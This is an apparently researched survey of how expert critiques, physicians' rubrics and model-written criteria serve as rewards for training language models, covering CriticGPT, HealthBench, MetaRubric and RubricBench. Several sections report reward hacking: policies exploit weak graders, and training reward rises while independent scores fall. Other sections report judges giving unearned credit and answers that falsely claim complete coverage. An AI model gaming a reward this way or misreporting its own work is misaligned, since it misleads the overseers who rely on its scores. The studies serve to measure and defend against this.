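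A critic is meant to catch bugs that human annotators miss, but an annotator who misses a bug won't notice when a critique misses it too. The researchers therefore paid annotators to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The annotators also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic with ordinary RLHF, using a reward model and PPO.

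When the researchers left out the inserted bugs, annotators agreed less often about which critique was better, and the resulting critics were much worse. By a rough extrapolation, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to get the same improvement in bug detection from a larger model alone.

For comparison, people from the group that supplied ChatGPT's training data wrote their own critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Other annotators, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time when the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, and over 80% of the time when it contained inserted bugs. CriticGPT also found many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did.

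McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance: the people made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the knowledge needed (of a particular Python library, for instance), and some of the bugs were very hard to find. More expertise would have helped mainly with the gaps in knowledge, and greater thoroughness with the shortage of comments. The researchers also thought some people could surely have outperformed the model, so the result applies to ordinary paid reviewers and not to the best specialists.

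CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivial things more often than people did. Its longer critiques found more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. When the researchers gave people CriticGPT's critique as a draft, people often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more thorough than the ones people wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's.

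The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had already rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second annotator found such a problem in only 6% of "flawless" answers.

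Those two percentages exaggerate how much the critiques helped reviewers. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which presumably had more errors than the others. A confident critique may also have persuaded some reviewers that a harmless detail was a serious fault. Even so, the critic clearly led people to many errors that a first annotator had missed, including in tasks other than programming.

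OpenAI didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted judgements would write better code, because running the whole process with and without critiques was too expensive. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics might introduce consistent new biases. If annotators all start from the same critic's draft, they may miss the same bugs or accept the same invented ones.

### Written feedback from a model acting as the expert

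CriticGPT's critiques were meant to improve annotators' judgement, while *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses critiques to improve the reward itself. The paper considers tasks that an expert can judge well but rarely has time to, so a weaker model has to do most of the grading. Training on the weaker model's grades works at first but soon leads to reward hacking. In the paper's method, the developer regularly collects the expert's written feedback on the policy's latest answers, uses it to correct the grader, and continues training.

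Both experiments used an AI model as the expert in place of a human. In one, the expert was Claude Opus 4.1, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, learned to write short stories. In the other, the expert was Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment research. The weak grader was a copy of the model in training. Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the average score, out of 100, by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured how much of that gain they could get with fewer expert scores.

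| How the weak grader used the expert | Share of the gain, stories | Share of the gain, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback used to improve it | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on the expert's feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's full written judgements | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

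Even the method in the first row needed some of the expert's scores to decide when to stop training. Rubrics helped with stories but did no better than the uncorrected grader on research plans. Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's reasoning worked much better for both.

The written reasons mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a story grader on the same amount of data but with only the scores, the policy began to exploit it within 200 training steps, and did so again after every correction. A grader trained on only the written feedback did as well as one trained on both. They also tried choosing which answers to show the expert, for example those on which the expert and the weak grader disagreed most. This improved the grader's instructions no more than choosing at random, which is a little surprising, since one might expect an expert's feedback to help most on difficult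 cases.

The experiment shows that detailed reasons can correct a flawed reward when the expert is a language model, but it is weaker evidence about human experts. Ye and Benton measured success by the expert model's own scores, so they showed that the policy learned to satisfy Opus, but a reader might not think the stories had improved. If Opus favored agreeable answers, the policy would have learned to give them. In the research experiment, the expert and the grader were also both Claude models, which may have made the feedback easier to learn from. Each method had only one or two training runs.

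Human experts would probably also write less, and the short explanations from HelpSteer's annotators didn't improve NVIDIA's reward models. The smallest fine-tuning experiment with stories began with 3,000 detailed judgements and added 1,500 in each later round. If a specialist spent 50 minutes on each, as OpenAI's code reviewers did, the first 3,000 would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

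## Physicians' criteria as a reward in HealthBench

Detailed written reasons are slow to produce, and each set applies to a single answer. Physicians can avoid this by writing a rubric, which lists what any good answer should include or leave out, rather than judging which of two answers is better. OpenAI collected such criteria on a large scale for HealthBench, a test of health advice released in May 2025. Other researchers have since used these criteria to train models.

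### Criteria and points

HealthBench has 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a user's message that the model has to answer. They cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages. OpenAI produced them partly with models and partly by having people probe for weaknesses, and selected them for difficulty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The 262 physicians who worked on the test had practised in 60 countries. Its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

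Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Does the Citation Matter?*: an answer earns 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. In the 3,474 English-language cases they graded, about 30% of the criteria described something an answer should avoid.

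A grading model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score for one conversation is

score = (points of all criteria met, positive and negative) / (sum of the positive points)

A model's overall score is the average of its scores on all conversations, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a user forgot yesterday's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks what to do today. The last criterion below comes from HealthBench, and the others are invented.

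| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to skip the missed dose and take today's usual one | +8 | met | not met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | not met | met |
| Advises telling the clinic that monitors the treatment | +3 | met | met |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | not met | met |

The positive points add up to 16. Answer A scores (8 + 3)/16 = 0.69, and answer B scores (5 + 3 − 8)/16 = 0. The effect of the penalty depends on how many positive points are available. If the rubric had 40, an answer that earned 30 of them but recommended the double dose would score (30 − 8)/40 = 0.55, although a physician comparing whole answers could reject it.

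The negative criteria are therefore worth examining separately. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points in September 2026. Where a physician had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained that claim.

### How well a model applies the criteria

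OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its verdicts with those of physicians using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "met" and "not met". Each F1 score combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect grader scores 1, and a coin toss scores about 0.5 when the verdicts are evenly split.

When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.681 against one another. The model therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a weak standard, because physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines this disagreement in detail.

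Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) got better agreement in *JHealthBench-L* by having a group that included physicians settle the disputed verdicts. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and tested nine grading setups against the settled verdicts. The best, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, had an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.76 between individual physicians. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because the physicians were compared with one another rather than with the settled verdicts. The Qwen grader was also slightly inconsistent, changing its verdict 7.3% of the time when it graded the same answer twice against an unchanged criterion.

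None of these tests shows how a grader performs once training has pushed a policy to raise its scores.

### Physicians as authors

OpenAI also had physicians write answers to HealthBench conversations, some working alone and others able to start from a model's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the unaided physicians scored lowest. Physicians improved the answers of September 2024 models by editing them, but did not improve those of the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1. The newer models' own answers matched or beat the physicians' in all five areas that HealthBench scores, including accuracy and completeness.

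OpenAI points out that physicians don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. The scoring also favours thoroughness, since each additional relevant point can earn credit and a superfluous one loses none unless a negative criterion covers it. A physician who gives only the two most important pieces of advice may write a more useful reply but score lower. GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the models that outscored the physicians.

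HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, addresses some of these objections. It uses real conversations between clinicians and chatbots. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the test, at least three physicians checked every example, and the scoring penalises length. The physicians who wrote answers for comparison had unlimited time and could search the web. They still scored below most of the models, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* shows:

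| Author of the answers | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Apart from OpenAI's specialised product, the best models lead the physicians by only 3 or 4 points.

On the original HealthBench, GPT-4o scored 0.32 and o3 scored 0.60 in 2025. Hisada and colleagues report the most recent scores on criteria derived from it, with 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.61 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.57 for GPT-6.1-Sol. These scores cover only the 79 Japanese conversations, so they can't be compared with o3's, but they show other companies' models doing well when OpenAI supplies neither the grader nor the final criteria.

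Training a model to imitate physicians' answers is unlikely to help if it already writes higher-scoring ones. Physicians' criteria could still help, because even the best models miss many of the points that physicians thought an answer should include. Meta's Llama 2 team made a similar argument when it moved its annotators from writing answers to comparing them. A rubric provides more information than a comparison, because the model's developer can also see what an answer was missing.

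However, some of the missing points come from flaws in the rubrics. Hisada and colleagues found that over a third of the problems they corrected were defects in the original HealthBench rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for first-aid instructions that were desirable. Another answer gained 7 points and lost 10 for the same advice to stop a medication, apparently because several physicians had written criteria that nobody reconciled.

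Other criteria were correct in only one country. One chest-pain case was written in Brazilian Portuguese, and the rubric for its Japanese translation still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers to the Japanese version met that criterion, although 48 gave the correct Japanese number, 119. Adapting the rubric for Japan raised the score of one Claude Opus 5.5 answer from 0.51 to 0.84.

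Such errors hardly affected the ranking of the 18 models, but rewording criteria changed 17.7% of the verdicts on them. A ranking averages over many verdicts, so individual mistakes can cancel out. Errors matter more in training, because a wrong criterion rewards bad answers to its prompt every time the prompt comes up.

### From a test to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper from Scale AI by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, turned this kind of test into a training method. It started with about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts, all with reference answers. OpenAI models turned each reference answer into a rubric, usually of seven or eight criteria, and marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

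One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours of treatment for severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting acidosis too quickly is risky. The rubric awards 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 4 for explaining why the correction should be partial. An answer that calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it would earn the points for the formula but not for the dose.

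The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like the RLOO algorithm in NVIDIA's experiments, GRPO rewards answers for scoring above the average for their prompt. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. The researchers tried two ways of computing the reward. In the explicit version, the judge checked each criterion, and the reward was

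r = (sum of the weights of criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

Here the rubric phrased pitfalls positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so an answer earned points by avoiding them. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This version worked better overall, perhaps because fixed weights don't suit every question.

The best version improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training with a judge that gave ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. The best version also did slightly but consistently better than training with a judge that could see the reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

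A separate experiment helps to explain where the gains came from. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested the results on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a rating after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
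| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Adding a reference answer to the judge's prompt raised the score by 7.8 points. Adding a rubric raised it by 8.1 points when the rubric was written without a reference answer, and by 12.0 points when it was written with one. So the structure of a rubric and the knowledge in a reference answer both helped. Imitating expert answers was the least effective method, which is consistent with what OpenAI found about answers written by physicians.

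Models wrote the 20,000 medical rubrics from reference answers in existing datasets, which limits how much expert judgement the rubrics contain. Gunjal and colleagues say that such answers may come from experts or from stronger models. If a reference answer recommends the wrong dose, the rubric written from it will reward that dose.

Experts may have the most to add when writing pitfall criteria, which penalize mistakes. The HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without these criteria in model-written rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that anticipating a model's most serious mistakes often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. A physician who has treated people after warfarin overdoses, for example, knows which mistake to look for. But the experiment didn't test whether pitfall criteria written by physicians would work better in training.

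GPT-4o-mini both provided the reward during training and graded the HealthBench answers afterwards, so part of the improvement may come from the policy learning what that grader rewards. The gains were smaller on the multiple-choice results, which don't have this weakness.

### Rubrics for law and finance

Many questions in law and finance also have no single correct answer. Scale AI built a test for these fields, *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), for which 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers had a law degree, and the finance professionals had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They based their questions on what they or their clients would ask.

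To make the weights more consistent, the professionals first chose one of six levels of importance for each criterion, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then gave it a weight within that level's range. Each criterion had to cover only one point and contain everything needed to check it. A second expert reviewed each task, and at the end an independent expert agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

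Experts agree with a criterion more readily than they agree on whether an answer meets it. On 101 tasks, two experts grading the same answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.54. The experts' macro-F1 with one another was 0.81, compared with 0.68 for HealthBench's physicians. The experts' narrower criteria may partly explain this difference, but the questions and answers also differed.

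The best models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of the tasks, the highest scores were 0.39 and 0.37. Akyürek and colleagues chose that half because models had done badly on it, so low scores were expected. The results date from November 2025, when GPT-5 models led, and today's models would probably do better. Models often reached a correct conclusion but left out steps in the reasoning. A rubric can include a criterion for each step, so it can penalize these omissions, which a reward based only on the conclusion would not do.

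PRBench is a test, but its weighted criteria could serve as a training reward in the same way as HealthBench's. They would also have the same weaknesses.

### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric covers only what its author thought of. Suppose answer A in the warfarin example also said that ibuprofen is fine for a headache. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, but none of the four criteria mentions it, so the score would stay at 0.69. A physician comparing two answers would probably notice the mistake.

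This matters more in training than in testing. If extra advice can earn points and is rarely penalised, training pushes the policy to include everything that might be relevant, and each addition could introduce a mistake the rubric doesn't cover.

The grader can also give credit for something the answer doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this "vacuous credit". In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines vary by region, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

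To see what this does to training, Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. They had three stronger models grade its answers to new prompts, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed that it was. With both judges, the training reward rose while the scores from the stronger models fell, which is reward hacking even though physicians wrote the criteria.

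They also took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 remove the content a particular criterion required. If the judges had been checking for that content, nearly all the credit should have disappeared.

| Judge | Credit kept after removing the required content | Credit kept after removing only general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

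Removing the required content reduced how often GPT-4o-mini gave credit by only about 11 percentage points more than removing general statements did. The newer judge did better but still gave credit in most cases where the required content had been removed. Some of GPT-5.5's edits may have left traces of that content, which would make the judges look worse than they are. Even so, the result casts doubt on part of the gain in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

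A single mistake of this kind can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose that asking for the patient's location is worth half the points, and that four answers deserve scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the first two ask the question. The average is 0.45, so GRPO makes those two more likely. If the judge wrongly credits the last answer with asking, its score rises to 0.7 and the average to 0.575. GRPO then makes the last answer more likely and the second less likely, even though the second did ask the question.

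### MetaRubric's repair

In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion, based on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit for the criterion is the lowest of the three. An answer that never asks for the patient's location scores zero for content, so it gets no credit even if the judge thinks it satisfies the criterion. An answer that states the wrong dose contains the required content but loses credit because of the other two scores.

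The reward also depends on the answer as a whole. It can't exceed a score for how well all the answer's claims are supported, which should help with errors the rubric's author didn't anticipate, and it falls if the answer is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. A small separate model also tries to answer factual multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, and the policy gets a higher reward if its answer contains the necessary facts.

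The method changes the rubric during training. It gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, and it rewrites vague criteria. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". In training one model on HealthBench, it revised 45% of the criteria at least once.

The table shows scores on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations. It includes Dr. GRPO, a modified version of the training algorithm without MetaRubric's changes.

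| Model | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8% | 10.6% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2% | 7.2% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.2% | 13.1% | 14.9% | 15.7% |

MetaRubric improved on ordinary GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points. It also raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions with known answers, by 6 to 20 points. But Dr. GRPO achieved most of these gains on both tests, and did slightly better than MetaRubric for one model on HealthBench Hard. Fan and Yoon trained each model only once per method, so differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

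Changing the original wording and weights mattered more to the Qwen3-4B score than checking for missing content. The score fell by 3.2 points when the researchers kept the original wording and weights throughout, and by 1.2 points when they removed both the checks for missing content and the limit on unsupported claims.

They also trained a new copy of the model on the final version of the rubric from the start. It scored 9.0%, which was lower than with ordinary GRPO and hardly higher than before training. If that result holds up, no single improved rubric is enough, and the criteria have to change along with the policy's mistakes. An expert who wrote a rubric before training would have to revise it during training, much as annotators have to compare fresh answers from each new model.

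In MetaRubric, language models made these revisions and checked that the meaning stayed the same. A physician might not always agree that it did. For example, an answer that gives the checkup schedule for several regions considers the patient's location, and could be more useful than one that only asks for it.

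## RubricBench and the attempt to replace expert judgement

MetaRubric let language models revise criteria that physicians had written. A developer could save far more money by not asking physicians at all. Developers have already replaced much of the human judgement in some fields, using automatic checks in mathematics and programming and AI feedback on harmful requests. It is less clear whether models can write rubrics for questions with no single correct answer. RubricBench, a benchmark published in March 2026, tests this directly.

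### Automatic checks

In 2023, OpenAI was still paying people to read mathematical solutions line by line. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset, PRM800K. It has about 800,000 labels, each marking one step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another only on whether the final answers were correct. They had each choose among 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The one trained on step labels chose a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other.

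Step labels carry more information about each solution because they show where it went wrong. But a program can check millions of final answers at almost no cost. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) relied on such verifiable rewards, comparing the model's final answer with the known one or running its code against tests. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up because it was hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and because the policy could exploit the reward model.

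People still have to write the problems, establish the right answers and design the tests. This can take a lot of expertise, but one verified answer is enough to grade any number of attempts. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConRub-Med* that open medical questions have no check this easy to apply. An answer may be partly right, leave something out, or contain one dangerous claim among many useful ones.

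### AI feedback

*Constitutional AI* replaced the crowd workers who had judged harmlessness with a model. Anthropic's researchers wrote a short list of principles, and the model decided which of two answers followed a given principle better. They then trained a policy on these comparisons and human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowd workers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained entirely on human comparisons, and it more often explained its refusals instead of evading the question.

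Researchers at Google compared the two kinds of feedback more directly in *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). In a summarisation task, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to its starting model 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human feedback 73% of the time. In a dialogue task testing harmlessness, they rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback and 76% after training on human feedback.

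These are strong results for judgements that most people can make. But the evaluators weren't specialists either, so the experiments show that a model can replace ordinary annotators when ordinary annotators judge the outcome. If a wrong dose would get past both the model and the evaluators, the comparison can't measure what a doctor would have added. People still write the principles, and in Anthropic's case they supplied all the helpfulness comparisons.

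### Rubrics written by models

A model asked to write a rubric tends to list general virtues such as clarity and completeness. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, get more specific criteria by showing the model a preferred answer and a rejected one and asking what separates them. The model then judges the same pair using its new rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if it leads to the wrong choice. They use the remaining rubrics to train two small models, one to write a rubric from the prompt alone and one to judge with it. At 8 billion parameters, this system averaged 70.1% on ten sets of test comparisons, 8.4 points above the best competitor of similar size.

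No expert wrote any of these rubrics, but they depend on existing comparisons of answers. Some of the comparisons came indirectly from people, including the annotators of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. For the science and medical prompts, they came from other reward models.

ConRub-Med uses agreement among several models as a substitute for a physician. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt. A fourth model removes faulty criteria and groups those with the same meaning, and a group is kept only if all three models contributed to it. When grading an answer, the judge gives +1 for each criterion the answer covers correctly, 0 for each it doesn't cover, and −1 for each it gets wrong. The researchers used this method to train a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

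| Training | HealthBench Hard score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| Rubrics from one model | 23.6 to 26.0 |
| Only criteria that all three models proposed | 32.7 |
| Also −1 for wrong statements | 36.4 |
| Also direct comparisons when all answers score the same | 39.0 |

GPT-5 Mini scored 37.7 on the same test, and the other two models scored below 16. So GPT-5 Mini, a small model, did slightly better than the best of the models that had written its rubrics.

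Two medical experts, who didn't know where the criteria came from, rated 99.3% of ConRub-Med's criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% for criteria from a single model. The check covered only 17 questions and could not show which important criteria were missing. Requiring models to agree makes such gaps more likely, because a criterion proposed by only one model is dropped, much as NVIDIA's cleaning rule could discard the judgement of the one annotator who had noticed a mistake. On the five other medical tests, scores changed by between −4.6 and +3.5 points, so the model had probably learned more about giving fuller answers than about medicine.

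Model-written rubrics are also improving quickly. *RubricHub* (2026), which pools criteria from several models, reports that a model scored 62.1 on HealthBench when trained with its rubrics, compared with 47.7 when trained with the earlier ones from *Rubrics as Rewards*.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) test draft criteria on actual answers. For each prompt, they collect five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one. They calculate each criterion's "edge", the share of the strong model's answers that satisfy it minus the share of the weak model's. If four of the five strong-model answers and one of the three weak-model answers satisfy a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. Rubricon picks the draft rubric with the highest average edge. A model then writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric may fail to penalise, and their faults become new criteria.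 Finally, Rubricon removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10 and any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

The researchers ranked eight answers to each prompt twice, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with experts' rubrics. Averaged over four benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method. Perfect agreement would be 1, but two experts' rubrics wouldn't agree perfectly either. On two of the benchmarks, Rubricon also had access to experts' reasoning or sample answers. The researchers work at Handshake AI, which also recruits experts to produce training data. They recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics, and say that this still saves a great deal of time.

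In a training experiment, Rubricon's rubrics raised a small model's HealthBench score by 20.5% relative to its starting point, and the final score was 4.5% higher than with the rival method's rubrics. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the physicians' own criteria, so it doesn't show how replacing those criteria affected the score.

Physicians had already written the criteria that measured these gains. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trains models with a cheaper substitute for physicians' rubrics but tests them with the originals, because testing with the substitute would be circular. Even if developers no longer need experts for training, they still need them to find out whether it worked.

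### The RubricBench experiment

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3. The pairs cover chat, instruction following, science and mathematics, programming, and safety. Each pair had to be difficult to judge in at least one of three ways. The prompt might have several requirements, some of them unstated. The worse answer might look better, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. Or the judgement might depend on an answer's reasoning as well as its conclusion.

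Nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral students in computer science and related fields, wrote the human rubrics. They saw the prompt but not the answers, so they couldn't tailor their criteria to the better answer. Two annotators worked independently on each prompt, and a senior reviewer combined their criteria into a list of 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions.

Guessing would score 50%. Conventional reward models scored between 47% and 50%, reward models that reason before scoring between 45% and 51%, and most ordinary model judges between 39% and 44%. One specially trained judge reached 54.5%, and the best systems that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Zhang and colleagues then tested the same judges with no rubric, with their own rubrics, and with the human rubrics.

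| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The judges scored between 22 and 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Evidently they could apply good criteria but not write them. A smaller test with people supports this. On 100 of the pairs, two human evaluators chose the better answer 92% of the time using human rubrics and only 61% using rubrics written by Gemini. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well these people did without a rubric, so it's unclear whether Gemini's criteria misled them or just didn't help.

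More computation didn't help either. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at around 57% when it generated more rubrics for each prompt, which suggests that the model-written rubrics share the same omissions. The model reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight.

### What the models' criteria missed

Zhang and colleagues compared the model-written rubrics with the human ones, matching criteria that had the same meaning. Depending on the method, the models recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria had no human match. The researchers call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, though a reasonable criterion could be missing from a short human list. The method that recovered the most human criteria started from general criteria chosen by people.

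In one example of these omissions, a user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query (a request to a common type of database) into the form used by a different database, MongoDB. The human rubric required the answer to admit that this isn't realistic and to handle a clearly defined subset. The model-written rubric demanded particular programming tools and treated "all cases" as a literal requirement, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything.

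Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required asking for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic. An answer that invented a rate of 3% passed the model's rubric, and one that asked for the rate failed.

The same tendency reduced accuracy most on safety. When asked to write criteria for a harmful request, the models often described how to fulfil it well, so a refusal scored badly. Judges using their own rubrics chose the better answer in 25% to 39% of the safety pairs, compared with around 90% or more using human rubrics. There were only about 80 safety pairs, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

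In each of these cases, the human annotator checked whether the request made sense, while the model accepted it as given. A person without a finance degree can notice that an interest rate is missing. RubricBench therefore provides strong evidence for human-written criteria but much weaker evidence for specialist-written ones. It didn't compare rubrics by specialists with rubrics by careful non-specialists, and an annotator without medical training might have written the same safety criteria.

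### How far the result reaches

The 27-point gap applies to pairs that the researchers chose because surface features were likely to mislead a judge. This explains how some judges did worse than guessing, since a judge that favours longer answers will choose wrongly whenever the worse answer is longer. There is much less to gain on ordinary pairs. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks for reward models, where it averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% when it wrote its own. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a similar result for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, where simple model-written rubrics reduced accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

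Hard pairs still matter a great deal in training, because reward hacking tends to produce answers that look better than they are.

The comparison also favours human rubrics because human preferences decide which answer counts as better. If people share a mistaken preference, human rubrics may reproduce it and score well as a result. The annotators wrote their rubrics without seeing the answers, which prevents the most obvious leak, but they may still have shared the general expectations of the people who chose between the answers. A better test for specialist fields would use outcomes or errors established independently of anyone's preference.

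The gap may also be much smaller in actual training. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment with HealthBench conversations, human-written rubrics had little or no advantage over model-written ones. One explanation is that most training prompts aren't as tricky as RubricBench's. Another is that the grader tended to give vacuous credit, which reduced the advantage of better criteria.

### Later attempts to close the gap

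Newer models alone have made little difference. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% on RubricBench without a rubric and 60.3% with rubrics it wrote itself. Rubricon reached 59.8%, even though that figure excludes pairs whose scores were too close to call. With self-written rubrics, GPT-5.4 scored only about 6 points higher than GPT-5.1, and part of that gap may come from differences in how the two groups ran the test. Models released since these tests may do better.

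Sun and colleagues' own method comes much closer, reaching 82.8% with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, compared with 83.1% for the same judge using human rubrics. Instead of writing a new rubric for each prompt, it draws on a bank of about 1,000 criteria, which a model wrote by asking what separates preferred answers from rejected ones. A small network selects criteria suited to the prompt, and six of them decide the comparison. The score for answer A against answer B is

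F = Σ αᵢ · wᵢ · zᵢ

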